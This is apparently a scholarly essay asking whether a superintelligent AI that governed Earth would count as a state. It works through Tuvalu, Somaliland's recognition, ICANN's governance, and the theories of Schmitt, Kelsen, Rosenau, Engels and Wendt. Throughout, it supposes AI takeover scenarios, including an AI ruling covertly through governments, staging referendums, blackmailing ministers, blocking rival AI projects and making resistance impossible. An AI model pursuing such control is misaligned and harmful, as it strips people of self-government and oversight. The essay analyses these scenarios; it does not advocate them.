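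The land under an AI's machines would normally be an existing state's territory. Estonia keeps a backup of important government data in Luxembourg, under an agreement that protects the servers much like an embassy, but the site is still Luxembourg's territory. An AI's data centre in Virginia would likewise be on American territory, whoever owned the site. The American government could give up the site, as Italy gave up the Vatican, and international law sets no minimum size for a state. Such a transfer might be the simplest way for an AI to acquire territory in law. Oddly, a few fenced hectares would then legally be the AI's territory while Lyon remained French, even if the AI ruled both.

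Obedience matters more to Weber and Mann, for whom a ruler's territory is the area where its rules bind anyone who is there. The pope has followers in Lyon, but his rules do not bind their atheist neighbours, so Lyon is not his territory. The open ruler's hygiene rules would bind every baker in the city, including one who had arrived that morning. The ruler through existing governments is closer to the pope. It commands ministers because of the posts they hold, and the baker obeys France. The background enforcer can stop a missile anywhere, but it has no territory in this sense because it gives nobody orders.

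Only the open ruler is likely to claim land as its own. A claim to the whole planet would break several existing rules. No state may own the high seas, and none may acquire land by force. If the AI had taken power by force, a lawyer might compare it to an army occupying 193 countries, since an occupier does not gain sovereignty over the land it holds. But the law of occupation was written for armies that belong to states.

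### A domain with no outside

A territory usually borders somewhere else. Weber wrote of a given territory and Mann of a demarcated one, and both were thinking of one area among several. International law requires less. Israel joined the UN in 1949 with its borders unsettled, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice observed that no rule requires a state's frontiers to be fully fixed. A state needs to govern a definite area, and the Earth's whole surface meets that requirement.

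The harder problem is distinguishing laws that apply to a territory from laws that apply to people wherever they go, as religious law applies to believers. If an AI's laws bound everyone on Earth, they would bind the same people whether they applied everywhere on Earth or to all human beings. The difference would show only if people left, for example to settle on Mars. The AI's rule would be territorial if its laws no longer bound them there. If the laws still bound them, the AI would be ruling a species, more as a church rules its members than as a state rules its land.

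Until then, the AI's domain could count as a territory in law, but it would lack much of what makes territory matter to the people inside it. The UN's refugee convention protects people who are *outside* their own country and fear persecution there. Nobody under a world ruler could meet that condition, however badly the ruler treated them.

### Members, subjects or copies

The people a state governs are its members if the state is in some sense theirs. The International Law Commission treated Tuvaluans as members when it made the end of their state depend on their consent. If human beings were members of a world state run by an AI, the state would belong to them and the AI would be its government. They could in principle dismiss the AI and keep their state, as the French keep theirs when a government falls.

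People could also be only subjects, bound by the AI's laws but with no share in making them. That may be enough for the Montevideo criteria, which require a population but do not mention its rights. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners without a vote, yet its statehood is not in dispute. But ruling a whole people who have no share in government looks more like colonialism. In 1960 the UN General Assembly condemned the "alien subjugation" of peoples, by which it meant rule by foreigners. Colonial peoples have a right to a state of their own, so the AI's eight billion subjects would have a strong claim to a state without the AI, and their existence would be only a weak argument that the AI was a state.

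The AI might instead count its own copies as its population. Vatican City is a partial precedent, because most of its few hundred citizens hold citizenship through their work for the Holy See and lose it when the work ends. But those citizens are people with lives apart from their posts, and copies of an AI might not be. The Cologne court's requirement of a communal life would be hard to apply to copies, and nobody knows whether a thousand identical ones are a thousand inhabitants or one. Lawyers would also have a practical reason not to count them, because anyone with some solid ground and enough computers could then produce a nation overnight.

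### States that no longer decide anything

Tuvalu's case matters most directly for an AI that rules through existing governments. If a state can survive the loss of its land, it can presumably survive the loss of control over its own affairs. The Baltic states survived annexation, and Somalia kept its UN seat for some two decades after 1991 while no government controlled the country. Under the AI, the UN's 193 members would still have their land, people, ministries and embassies. Their delegations would still vote in New York, but the AI would choose how they voted. France would still owe its debts, and it could sue Germany in The Hague with the AI directing both sides.

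How far the law should protect such states depends on why they continue to exist, which the 2026 declaration left out. If the reason is stability, the presumption that they continue also protects the AI's arrangement, because it gives everyone a reason to keep treating obedient governments as the real authorities. If the reason is self-determination, the presumption protects the French people's claim to govern themselves, even while they cannot do so. People who regained control from the AI could take over France's existing treaties, borders and property without founding a new state, much as the Baltic states resumed their independence in 1991.

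An AI might prefer to end those claims with a vote. Under the Alliance of Small Island States' rule, a people can give up its state if it freely chooses to, and an AI that controlled the government could arrange a referendum and persuade the voters. Something similar happened in the Baltic states in July 1940. With Soviet troops in each country, voters could choose only from approved candidates, and the new parliaments then asked to join the Soviet Union. The American government dismissed the procedure within days, which it could do because it was not under Soviet control. If an AI ruled through every government, none would be free to reject the vote.

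## Somaliland: whether a state needs recognition by others

Tuvalu may remain a state after losing its land because other governments want to keep treating it as one. Somaliland, in the Horn of Africa, has had land, people and a government since 1991, but for 34 years no member of the United Nations recognised it as a state. If statehood depends on recognition, an AI could control the whole Earth without being a state, and once it had no rivals, there would be no other state left to recognise it.

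### Thirty-four years without recognition

British Somaliland became independent on 26 June 1960 and five days later merged with the neighbouring former Italian colony to form Somalia. In the 1980s many people in the former British territory rebelled against Somalia's dictator, Siad Barre, whose air force bombed their largest city, Hargeisa. Barre fell in January 1991, and in May the rebels declared Somaliland independent again.

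*Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition* (Tekuya, 2026) reports that Somaliland has since acquired its own currency, army and police force, and missions in London, Washington and several other capitals. It has about 6.2 million people, and Ethiopia and Kenya accept its passports. In its first presidential election, in 2003, the electoral commission counted a winning margin of 80 votes out of nearly half a million, and the loser eventually accepted the result. In 2024 the opposition won and took office peacefully, according to ISHR's *Somaliland overview of political evolution and democratic practices*.

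Somaliland's record of self-government has weaknesses. Freedom House's *Somaliland* (2026) gives the territory 47 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and criticises its frequent postponement of elections and its treatment of journalists. In 2023 clan militias drove Somaliland's forces out of the area around Las Anod, in the east. The militias still held the area a year later, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025), and the local administration was seeking ties with Somalia.

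The main legal obstacle to recognition is a pledge African governments made in 1964 to respect the borders they had inherited at independence, because nearly all of them feared secession. Tekuya argues that this pledge, now part of the African Union's founding treaty, forbids African states from recognising a breakaway region unless the parent state agrees, as Ethiopia did for Eritrea and Sudan did for South Sudan. Somaliland replies that it is only returning to the borders it had as an independent state for five days in 1960.

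On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland. The Security Council met within days, and most speakers objected. The United States defended Israel's right to decide but did not recognise Somaliland. Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem in June 2026 (allAfrica, *Somalia*, 2026), and on 1 November an Israeli ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli Ambassador to Somaliland Michael Lotem presents credentials*). Somalia declared the appointment void. In September a Somali minister had said that no broad wave of recognition had followed Israel's decision, but he asked Arab governments to help prevent one (allAfrica, *Somalia Urges Arab States to Block Wider Recognition of Somaliland*, 2026).

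### The rice that nobody could collect

Somalia, by contrast, became a state without a government. Just before Barre fell, it had paid for a cargo of rice. Fighting in Mogadishu kept the ship from unloading, so the rice was sold and an English court held the money. Lawyers claimed it on behalf of an interim government, but in 1992 the judge refused to hand it over because the interim authorities controlled too little of the country to count as a government. The money still belonged to the Republic of Somalia, which had no government to receive it.

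The United States took a similar position. It never stopped regarding Somalia as a state, but it recognised no Somali government between 1991 and January 2013. Freedom House (2026) notes that both Somaliland and the Islamist group al-Shabaab still contest the government's control of its territory. Parts of southern Somalia held direct local elections on 25 December 2025, the day before Israel's announcement. In *Somalia's elections*, Ali (2026) called them a milestone, though Somaliland had been holding direct elections for more than twenty years.

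### Two theories of recognition

Under the *declaratory theory*, an entity becomes a state by meeting certain factual conditions, usually the Montevideo criteria, and recognition only acknowledges this. Under the *constitutive theory*, recognition makes it a state. Tekuya calls the constitutive theory the traditional view and the declaratory theory the more widely held one today. Israel's delegate relied on the declaratory theory at the Security Council when he described recognition as an acknowledgement of "a long-established reality", according to the United Nations' *Israel’s Recognition of Somaliland Triggers Sharp Divides*.

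The main objection to the constitutive theory is that it makes statehood relative. Under the theory, Somaliland is now a state for Israel but not for Kenya. Before Israel recognised it in December 2025, it would have had no duty as a state not to invade Ethiopia. It seems perverse that governments could free a neighbour from the laws of war and peace by refusing to recognise it.

The declaratory theory avoids that result but does not easily explain who decides whether the facts are good enough. Somaliland governs most of the territory it claims, but not Las Anod. Whether that is effective control is a matter of judgment, and usually no court has the power to settle it. In *Recognition in International Law* (1941), the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that facts have legal consequences only once somebody with authority has established them, as a court establishes that one person owes another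 money. International law leaves that task to each existing state, so Kelsen accepted that statehood was relative.

Rhodesia is another difficulty for the declaratory theory. Its white minority, about one inhabitant in twenty, declared independence from Britain in 1965 and governed the country for fourteen years. It had people, land and a working government, but the Security Council told all states not to recognise "this illegal authority", and none did. Many lawyers conclude that the factual criteria are not enough, and that a new state must not come into being by unlawful force or by denying a people self-determination.

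Somalia's position fits neither theory. Its delegate told the Council that Somaliland was legally incapable of making agreements with other countries and that Israel's recognition was void. On this view, neither thirty-four years of self-government nor recognition by another state can make Somaliland a state without Somalia's consent. Under the same rule, an AI that set out to replace every state on Earth would need the consent of all of them.

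### Could other states recognise an AI?

If an AI took over Iceland's government and ruled openly while other countries stayed independent, Iceland would still be a state, and foreign governments would only have to decide whether to deal with the AI. Britain stopped formally recognising governments in 1980 and now deals with whoever appears to be in control, so it might never have to take a position on the AI's legal status.

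A new state would find it harder to gain recognition if an AI had proclaimed it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law treats AI systems as objects, like cars or dogs, wherever the question has been decided. Objects have no rights or duties, and someone else is responsible for the harm they do.

The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, sees no barrier to states giving an AI legal personality. States have already given it to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand, and he expects that if one state gave it to an AI, others would probably recognise it. But he thinks no state should grant it yet, because the makers of a dangerous machine could then blame the machine, and its victims would be left to sue a legal person that owned nothing.

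Legal personality of this kind would make the AI more like a company than a state. Toyota can own land and sue people in many countries, but nobody would give it a seat at the UN. The AI also wouldn't need to be a legal person to rule a state, because a state is distinct from its ruler. Alexander and colleagues make a similar distinction about rivers. They argue that when the law makes a river a person, the person is strictly an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the water remains an object. Foreign governments could likewise recognise a country governed by an AI and still regard the AI as equipment. The country could then sue its neighbours even though the AI ruling it could not own property.

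One of Chesterman's options for lawmakers is to reserve legal personality for human beings and their collective institutions. Such a law would not prevent this arrangement, since a country full of people is presumably a collective human institution. Chesterman also observes that the state grants legal personality, so an AI that made a country's laws could probably grant it to itself.

How the AI came to power would matter more for recognition than its being a machine. If it had conquered its territory, other states would have a duty not to recognise the result. If it had taken power peacefully but excluded the population from government, lawyers could compare it to Rhodesia's white-minority government. An AI that won a free referendum would be in a much stronger position. None of these writers discusses an AI that seeks recognition, so these conclusions are inferences from the rules for human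 claimants.

The background enforcer would not ask for recognition, but if governments discovered it, they might try to negotiate with it, for example over whether it would let them use a missile to shoot down an approaching asteroid. Such talks would not make it a state, since governments also negotiate with rebels and kidnappers, and usually say that they are not recognising them.

### When no other state is left

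Once an open ruler had absorbed every other state, the two theories would lead to different conclusions. Under the declaratory theory, it could still be a state if it met the criteria, since that theory doesn't require recognition by others. But its statehood would have lost most of its use, because a state's standing in international law consists largely of rights and duties towards other states, such as the right not to be invaded, and no other state would exist.

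Under the constitutive theory, whether a governing superintelligence is a state depends on the order of events. Suppose Germany, the last independent country, recognises the AI's state on Monday and joins it on Tuesday. If statehood needs continuing recognition, the AI's state absurdly ceases to exist on Tuesday, just as its power becomes complete. If Monday's recognition is permanent, the AI's state survives, but an otherwise identical AI that conquered Germany on Sunday, before anyone recognised it, could never become a state. The same problem arises for the first states, because no earlier states existed to recognise them.

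The AI might try to solve the problem by leaving a few countries nominally independent so that they could recognise it. South Africa's white government tried something similar. From 1976 it declared four of the territories it had set aside for black South Africans, which critics called Bantustans, to be independent states. South Africa recognised them and they recognised one another, but no other country did, because South Africa had created them and paid most of their bills. If an AI ruled through existing governments, recognition by all 193 UN members would count for no more than recognition by the Bantustans, because the AI would control the governments granting it.

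Chesterman suggests that with superintelligence the question may become "whether they will recognize us". Native American tribes are a rough precedent. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes, which have their own governments and often their own courts and police. In 1831 the Supreme Court called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation". In the 1950s and 1960s Congress withdrew federal recognition from more than a hundred tribes, stripping their governments of legal standing even though the tribes had governed themselves long before the United States existed. Under an open ruler, France might similarly keep its parliament and courts for as long as the AI chose to recognise them.

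### Schmitt: no state without a possible enemy

Both theories of recognition assume that the idea of a state ruling everyone makes sense. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended its regime in print, denied this. In *The Concept of the Political* (Schmitt 2007, translated from a 1932 text), he argued that a world state "could only be loosely called a state".

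For Schmitt, politics depends on the possibility that people will divide into friends and enemies who are prepared to kill one another. A dispute about wages or religion becomes political when it is intense enough to divide people like this. A people exists politically as long as it decides for itself who its enemies are. A state therefore requires at least one other organised group that could be an enemy, and humanity as a whole has none, "at least not on this planet". Schmitt thought people united only by a worldwide economy and transport system would have no stronger political bond than passengers on the same bus.

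Schmitt also set a second condition, which weakens the case against a world state: politics would disappear only if civil war had become impossible as well. A world government that faced armed rebels, or could face them, would still have enemies, so his reasoning may allow a single world government as long as people can still fight it. On this reading, a superintelligence that ruled openly and faced a human resistance movement could be a state, but would stop being one once it had made all resistance impossible. Weber would expect nearly the opposite, since crushing the rebels would strengthen its monopoly of force.

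The background enforcer is harder to classify. Schmitt wrote that a people who let a protector choose their enemies have come under the protector's political rule. By that standard, France would have lost its political independence to the enforcer, even if French voters had never heard of it. The enforcer also seems to have enemies of its own, since it decides which AI projects to stop. But Schmitt tied enmity to people's readiness to kill and be killed, and a machine that disables another machine's power supply puts nobody's life at risk.

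Schmitt thought that power would remain even if politics disappeared. He asked who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organisation, and dismissed the hope that things would run themselves. An AI that had ended all conflict could hold this power. In Schmitt's terms, it would be a ruler with more power than any state but without a state's political character.

### Does a group need an outsider?

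In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* (2005), the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh challenged the idea behind Schmitt's argument, that a group needs other groups to have an identity. A common argument for this idea compares groups to individuals. A child raised without any human contact would probably never come to see herself as a person among others. If individuals need others to have an identity, the argument goes, then groups must need other groups.

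Abizadeh calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. An individual needs somebody else to recognise her, but the members of a group can recognise one another as members and can also recognise the group itself. Islanders who believed the rest of the world was uninhabited could still share a name, laws and a sense of belonging together.

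Any identity involves a contrast with something, but Abizadeh argues that the contrast does not require an actual rival. Vegetarians differ from people who eat meat, but they would still be vegetarians if everybody gave up meat. A united humanity could define itself against its own past, as many Europeans after 1945 defined themselves against the Europe that had fought two world wars.

Abizadeh also accuses Schmitt of conflating two kinds of sovereignty. Internal sovereignty is final authority over the people inside a state, and external sovereignty is independence from powers outside it. A world state could have internal sovereignty even if there were no outside powers for it to be independent of. The two can seem inseparable because modern states have usually had both.

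This shows that a world state is conceivable, but not that people would feel loyal to it. Abizadeh admits that a shared global identity may face many obstacles, and a common enemy has often been the quickest way to unite people. His argument also concerns human beings who identify with one another, so under AI rule it matters whether they would count the AI as one of them. If they did not, humanity would have an outsider on this planet after all, as its government. People might feel more united than ever, but against the AI. In Schmitt's terms, there would then be two political groups on the same territory.

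### Kelsen: the state as a legal order

Kelsen, Schmitt's opponent in the legal debates of the 1920s and 1930s, defined the state without requiring an enemy or a feeling of unity. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) he argued that a state is a legal order of a particular kind. He thought that people who imagine the state as a being that stands behind the law and makes it are only personifying the legal order.

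He regarded law as a system of rules that attach penalties to certain kinds of conduct, and somebody has to apply those penalties. In a society that settles murders by feud, the victim's relatives do so. If custom determines whom they may kill and when, they are enforcing law, but the legal order is decentralised and there is no state. A state exists once specialised bodies, such as courts and police, have taken over enforcement. International law is still largely decentralised, since a wronged country often has to enforce its own rights.

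The two stages differ in degree. If an international court acquired power over all disputes, and then a police force to enforce its judgments, international law would gradually become the law of a world state. Kelsen considered such a state possible but distant, and in *Peace through Law* (1944) he proposed a court with compulsory jurisdiction as the first step.

Like Anzilotti, Kelsen usually placed a state directly under international law. A world state would have no separate international law above it, but this does not seem a serious problem, because on Kelsen's account the state and international law would have merged.

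An open ruler would very probably be a state by this definition. It would have published laws, courts and a central means of enforcement. For Kelsen, anyone who performs a function that the legal order assigns is one of its organs. He was thinking of people, but because the definition depends on the function, it extends to machines more easily than Weber's idea of a staff. Kelsen does not require the ruled to believe that the order is rightful. The order has to be effective on the whole, and those who treat it as law have to presuppose that people ought to obey its constitution. He called this presupposition the *basic norm*, and acknowledged that an anarchist might refuse to make it and see only force.

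The background enforcer would not qualify as a state, because it attaches no penalties to anything and only makes certain acts fail. An AI that ruled through existing governments would not be a state either. Even if it decided every statute in France and Brazil, they would remain separate legal orders. French judges would apply French law and Brazilian judges Brazilian law, with no common court. Neither constitution would make the AI an organ of its country, and no law would name it as their ruler.

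## The internet's naming system: governance without government

Kelsen thought a legal order needs somebody to penalise those who break its rules. The internet's naming system has few penalties, yet nearly every network in the world follows it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company founded in California in 1998, coordinates the system without an army, police or territory. If its rules can hold worldwide without a world state to enforce them, an AI's rules might too, but that depends on why networks comply.

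### A list that nearly every network uses

Computers on the internet find one another by number. When the baker in Lyon opens a flour mill's website, whose name ends in .fr, her internet provider must turn that name into a number. If it has no recent answer saved, it asks a root server, which refers it to the French organisation that runs .fr. That organisation's computers refer it to the mill's, which supply the number. Every root server holds a copy of one short file, the root zone, which lists more than 1,400 endings such as .fr and .com and the computers responsible for each. Twelve independent organisations run the root servers, including NASA and the University of Maryland.

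ICANN decides which new endings the file will include and who may run them. In 2019 it let the retailer Amazon's application for .amazon proceed, despite objections from Brazil and its neighbours. Its contracts also affect people who have never dealt with it. Anyone who registers a .com name must accept arbitration if a trademark owner complains, so a panel in Geneva can take a name away from a shopkeeper in Manila unless she goes to court. ICANN avoids deciding what counts as a country by following a list of country codes kept by the International Organization for Standardization. Somaliland is not on the list, so it has no ending of its own.

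In most countries no law requires a provider to use ICANN's file. An engineer could load a different one in an afternoon, and a few small rivals exist. But if the baker's provider switched to a file that gave .shop to another company, she might type a supplier's address and reach a stranger's website. Providers use ICANN's file because everyone they want to reach uses it. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code needs people to spot and penalise holdouts, but a network that abandons ICANN's file cuts itself off without anyone having to penalise it.

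Before ICANN existed, one computer scientist, Jon Postel, managed much of this work. In January 1998 he emailed eight of the root servers' operators and asked them to copy the file from his computer instead of from the American government's contractor. All eight did so, although he had no legal power over them. Then the White House objected, and he told them to switch back.

The American government kept a formal veto for another eighteen years. Verisign, the company that edits the root zone, needed authorisation for every change from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Some members of Congress feared that giving up this role would let authoritarian governments seize control, and four states sued to keep the role in place. A federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and ICANN's contract with the government expired on 1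 October 2016. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) records that it released Verisign from the need for authorisation on 20 October. ICANN and Verisign had already spent 90 days testing a parallel system that worked without NTIA's approval. Users noticed no difference, which suggests that the veto was not the reason networks had been complying.

### Ukraine's request

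On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to remove Russia from the internet. According to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*, he asked it to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and .su, the Soviet Union's domain, which was still in use three decades after the country dissolved. He also asked it to help revoke the certificates that let browsers confirm they have reached the right site, and to shut down the root servers in Russia.

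ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain*). *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (Olive, 2022) explained that, for country domain endings, ICANN mostly checks requests that come from inside the country concerned. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* said the request arguably misunderstood the extent of ICANN's powers.

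ICANN could not have done some of what Fedorov wanted, since other companies issue the certificates and independent organisations run the root servers. But he also asked it to revoke .ru, which is only a few lines in a file that ICANN and Verisign maintain. If they had deleted those lines and the root servers' operators had accepted the change, Russian sites would have become unreachable from most other countries within a couple of days, as saved copies of the lines expired. Networks inside Russia could have kept using an old copy of the file, and a 2019 Russian law had provided for a national backup. Every other government would then have known that its own country's domain might be removed next. China or India might have set up a rival file as a precaution, and ICANN's would no longer have been the one that everybody used.

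ICANN would therefore probably lose its power if it used that power against the countries that rely on it. Bostrom's singleton, by contrast, must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy, including a mass departure.

That March, a group of internet specialists and others proposed a different kind of sanction in *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022). A new body would publish lists of military and propaganda sites, and each network could choose whether to block them. So even people who favoured sanctions planned to rely on the networks' consent.

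### Rosenau's test of acceptance

The political scientist James Rosenau (1992), in *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics*, called arrangements of this general kind governance without government. Both are systems of rule that pursue goals, but a government is backed by formal authority and police who can overcome defiance, while governance is backed by shared goals and may have no legal basis or police. Rosenau concluded that governance works only if most of those it affects accept it, or at least the most powerful of them do. He thought governments can function even when most people oppose their policies.

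Rosenau also argued that governance is always effective, because when it stops working people call the result anarchy or chaos. A government that stops working is still a government, though a weak one. He therefore thought that a deeply divided country whose ministers hold office but can't get anything done might have government without governance.

He described governance as order plus intention. Prices in a market can be orderly without anybody intending it, because sellers try to get as much as they can and buyers try to pay as little as they can. An inspector who looks for unfair practices is governing, because the inspector intends to keep the market in order.

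ICANN passes Rosenau's test. Its staff maintain the file on purpose, most governments and network operators accept it, and it would stop working if they didn't. It hardly matters that few internet users have heard of ICANN, because the operators are the ones who could wreck the system by leaving it. But the test doesn't measure moral legitimacy, since a cartel of the ten strongest governments could pass it by accepting an arrangement that billions of people hated.

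### The shadow of hierarchy

ICANN may not be free of government influence. In 2020 a private equity firm wanted to buy the company that runs .org, the domain many charities use. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, including ICANN, urged ICANN to block the sale and hinted at legal action. ICANN blocked the sale two weeks later.

Political scientists call this kind of influence the *shadow of hierarchy*. Companies often cooperate voluntarily because a government could otherwise impose rules on them. In 1998, for instance, European carmakers promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions from their new cars, knowing that the European Commission might legislate if they did nothing. They missed their target, and the European Union passed a law.

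*Governance with/out Government* (Börzel 2010) describes a dilemma that the shadow creates. People most need companies and charities to do a government's work when that government is weak. But a weak government cannot make a credible threat, so companies have less reason to help. The government may also be reluctant to work with them, for fear that they will take over its agencies. If this argument is right, voluntary governance should be rarest under weak governments, where people need it most.

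Börzel and Risse argue in *Governance without a state* (2010) that other pressures can stand in for a strong government. Börzel lists the shadow of anarchy, an external shadow of hierarchy, the market and traditional communities as substitutes. A mining company, for example, might pay for a town's security because disorder would close the mine (the shadow of anarchy) or because a government abroad could penalise it (an external shadow of hierarchy). The fear of disorder seems closest to what keeps networks using ICANN's file, since each would suffer if the internet split. Börzel later cautioned in *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (2012) that a state does more for governance than threaten to impose rules, and that governance may need some statehood to be effective and legitimate.

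### Do people in weak states go without?

In *Taking the State (Back) Out?*, Lee, Walter-Drop and Wiesel (2014) studied more than 150 countries and found little evidence of a consistent relationship between the strength of a country's state and the provision of six kinds of collective goods and services, including security, health and education.

*External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) plots countries' services against an index of statehood, which combines a state's hold on the means of violence with its capacity to raise taxes. Countries that scored 0.9 or more provided most services. Those at 0.4 or below did badly, particularly on health, infrastructure and basic subsistence, though they did not fail at everything. Most countries fall between the two scores, where services varied enormously, and neither income per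 head nor democracy accounted for the variation. A state's strength therefore helps predict services at the extremes, but within the very wide middle range it tells you little about whether people have clinics and schools.

*The Pillars of Governance* (2016), a later working paper by the same researchers, gives more detail. It measures results by violent deaths, underweight children, life expectancy, pupils per teacher, access to electricity and fine dust in the air. It splits statehood into three parts and compares them with eight other possible explanations. The fullest version of the combined analysis covers only 75 countries because many others lacked some of the data.

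| Difference between countries (one standard deviation) | Associated difference in overall results (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State's monopoly of force | 0.01 |
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 0.03 |
| Ability to enforce rules, judged by the cost of a lawsuit | 0.17 |
| Girls' share of primary school places | 0.39 |

Only the figure for girls' schooling was large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. One exception was that better bureaucracy was associated with wider internet access, so the network that ICANN coordinates may reach more people where the state works well. Another was that statehood predicted people's satisfaction with services better than it predicted the services themselves.

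These results call for caution because the data compare countries at roughly one time, so they cannot show what causes what. They also treat Somalia as a single case, although Mogadishu and Somaliland differed greatly. Honduras, Venezuela and El Salvador scored well for their monopoly of force despite having more than 60 murders per 100,000 people a year. When Lee and colleagues gave such outliers less weight, the monopoly of force was then associated with fewer violent deaths. The method may also miss some of the state's effects. If a strong state builds schools for girls, and those girls later have healthier children, the analysis counts the improvement as an effect of schooling rather than of the state.

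Case studies suggest that acceptance matters more than the strength of the state. Krasner and Risse summarise their journal special issue as "no legitimacy, no success", meaning legitimacy in the sociological sense. Outside organisations could hand out mosquito nets and treat tuberculosis even in stateless central Somalia, because people there accepted the help. HIV treatment had no chance in Puntland, in the north-east, where influential politicians and much of the population objected to anyone dealing with the disease at all. In *Governance Under Anarchy*, Börzel and Risse (2021) also treat acceptance as central, along with trust between citizens and fair institutions that suit their task.

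Legitimacy is necessary in these cases because the work needs people's cooperation. A charity treating tuberculosis needs the patient to keep taking her pills for months, whereas an AI that disables a missile doesn't need the general to do anything. The evidence from weak states therefore shows that people can have public services without much of a state, but it offers little support for the idea that they can be governed without anyone's agreement.

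### What happens when people refuse

Rosenau was writing about human institutions, so applying his test to an AI is an inference. The test makes sense only if it concerns the approval of the people under the AI's rule. A governing superintelligence would be the most powerful party in the world, so if its own approval counted, every such AI would pass.

The background enforcer resembles ICANN in its narrow task and worldwide reach, but its power would not depend on people accepting it. A network operator who rejects ICANN's file can use another and live with the consequences, and if enough operators did so, ICANN's rules would cease to matter. If every general on Earth rejected the enforcer's ban on war, their missiles would still fail to launch. The enforcer would therefore not be governance in Rosenau's sense, even though it also lacks the offices and laws that would make it a government.

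The enforcer is more likely to count as governance under a looser definition. Lee and colleagues count any institutionalised social coordination that provides collective goods as governance, and peace is a collective good. Rosenau also lists preventing conflict from tearing a society apart among the things every lasting system has to do, along with coping with outside challenges, finding resources and setting goals. The enforcer would prevent such conflict and leave most of the other tasks to states such as France and Brazil. But "control" seems a more accurate term than "social coordination" when a machine stops people from acting and they need not adjust to one another.

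An open ruler is a government by Rosenau's definition, because it has formal authority and machines to enforce it. Whether it also provides governance depends on how much it needs its subjects. In Rosenau's account, even East Germany, a police state with laws and guards to keep people from leaving, relied on most families' acquiescence. In the autumn of 1989, family after family decided to go, and within weeks the system was collapsing. An AI with a machine at every crossing point could have kept them all in. It would then have been an effective government without governance. Rosenau did not consider this case, since his examples of government without governance were governments too paralysed to act.

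An AI that ruled through existing governments could pass the test, but only if presidents and ministers knew they were following it, shared its aims and could stop. They are among the most powerful people it would affect, and its rule would end if they withdrew their acceptance. That would be governance without government worldwide, with the AI in a position like ICANN's. If they obeyed because the AI was blackmailing them, they would not have accepted a shared goal. If they didn't know that it made their decisions, they would have accepted its advice but not its rule. And if it could replace any minister who refused, it would rule whether or not they agreed.

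### Engels and the administration of things

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, expected the state to become unnecessary. In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), he forecast that "the government of persons" would give way to "the administration of things", an idea he traced to the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon. Engels saw the state as a means for one class to hold down another. Once society as a whole owned the factories and land, there would be no class left to hold down. The state would have less and less to do, and would die out without anyone abolishing it.

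Engels thought authority would outlast the state. In *On Authority* (1873), he pointed out that a cotton mill has to start at a fixed hour whoever owns it, and a railway needs someone with the authority to decide when the trains run. He expected such functions to lose their political character and become simple administration.

ICANN's daily work fits this description fairly well. Someone would have to make sure that two companies don't both run .shop even in a society without classes or conflict. The disputes over .amazon and .ru fit it less well, because people wanted different things and ICANN had to refuse some of them. Engels might have replied that these disputes, one over a retailer's claim to a river's name and the other over a war between states, belong to the kind of society he expected to end.

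Engels's forecast does not fit the background enforcer, even though the enforcer deals only with things such as missiles and computers. People built those missiles and want to launch them, and the enforcer acts on the machinery to stop them. A device that acts only on objects can still govern the people who use them, which is a difficulty with technological management generally. Engels expected coercion to end because the conflict behind it had ended, whereas the enforcer would be needed only if the conflict continued. If everyone agreed never to fight or to build a rival AI, the enforcer would have nothing to do, but trains would still need a timetable and the internet would still need its list of names.

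An AI that planned production with everyone's agreement would be a better match. Engels might have regarded it as a more capable version of the railway official, and the open ruler could become such an AI if people stopped giving it reason to seize an oven. But if it overrode people who disagreed with its plans, it would still be governing persons. It, and not its subjects, would also command the machines on which everyone's living depended. Engels expected the state to die out only after that sort of division had disappeared.

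## Wendt's world state: a theory driven by the demand for recognition

Engels expected the state to die out, whereas the political scientist Alexander Wendt expects states to merge into a single one covering the whole Earth. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described him as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations. In a 2003 article, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his argument did not depend on the date. He thought it would emerge because people will not put up forever with being treated as inferiors, but he did not consider a ruler whom nobody could resist.

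Wendt used "inevitable" roughly as a biologist might in saying that a puppy inevitably becomes a dog. The puppy doesn't aim to become one, and disease may kill it first, but otherwise it will grow into a dog. He allowed that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could stop a world state from forming, and that countries could take many routes to it and sometimes go backwards. But he claimed that every arrangement short of a world state contains some source of trouble that will eventually upset it, and that a world state does not. He called this a teleological explanation, meaning one that explains a process by the end towards which it tends. In his account, the pressure towards that end comes from conditions that exist all along, above all anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and not from the future causing the present.

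### Four marks of a state

Wendt took four features of a state from Weber's definition, but limited the monopoly of force to organised violence. A state has a *monopoly of force* if the people who control its weapons act as a team and cannot decide to fight independently of one another. It has *legitimacy* if the people under its power think it is right for that power to exist, which excludes armed gangs but not kings or popular dictators. It has *sovereignty* if its society gives it the exclusive right to enforce the law, whether or not other states agree. It has *corporate agency* if its members can act consistently as one agent, because they think of themselves as a "We" and will put the group's judgment above their own.

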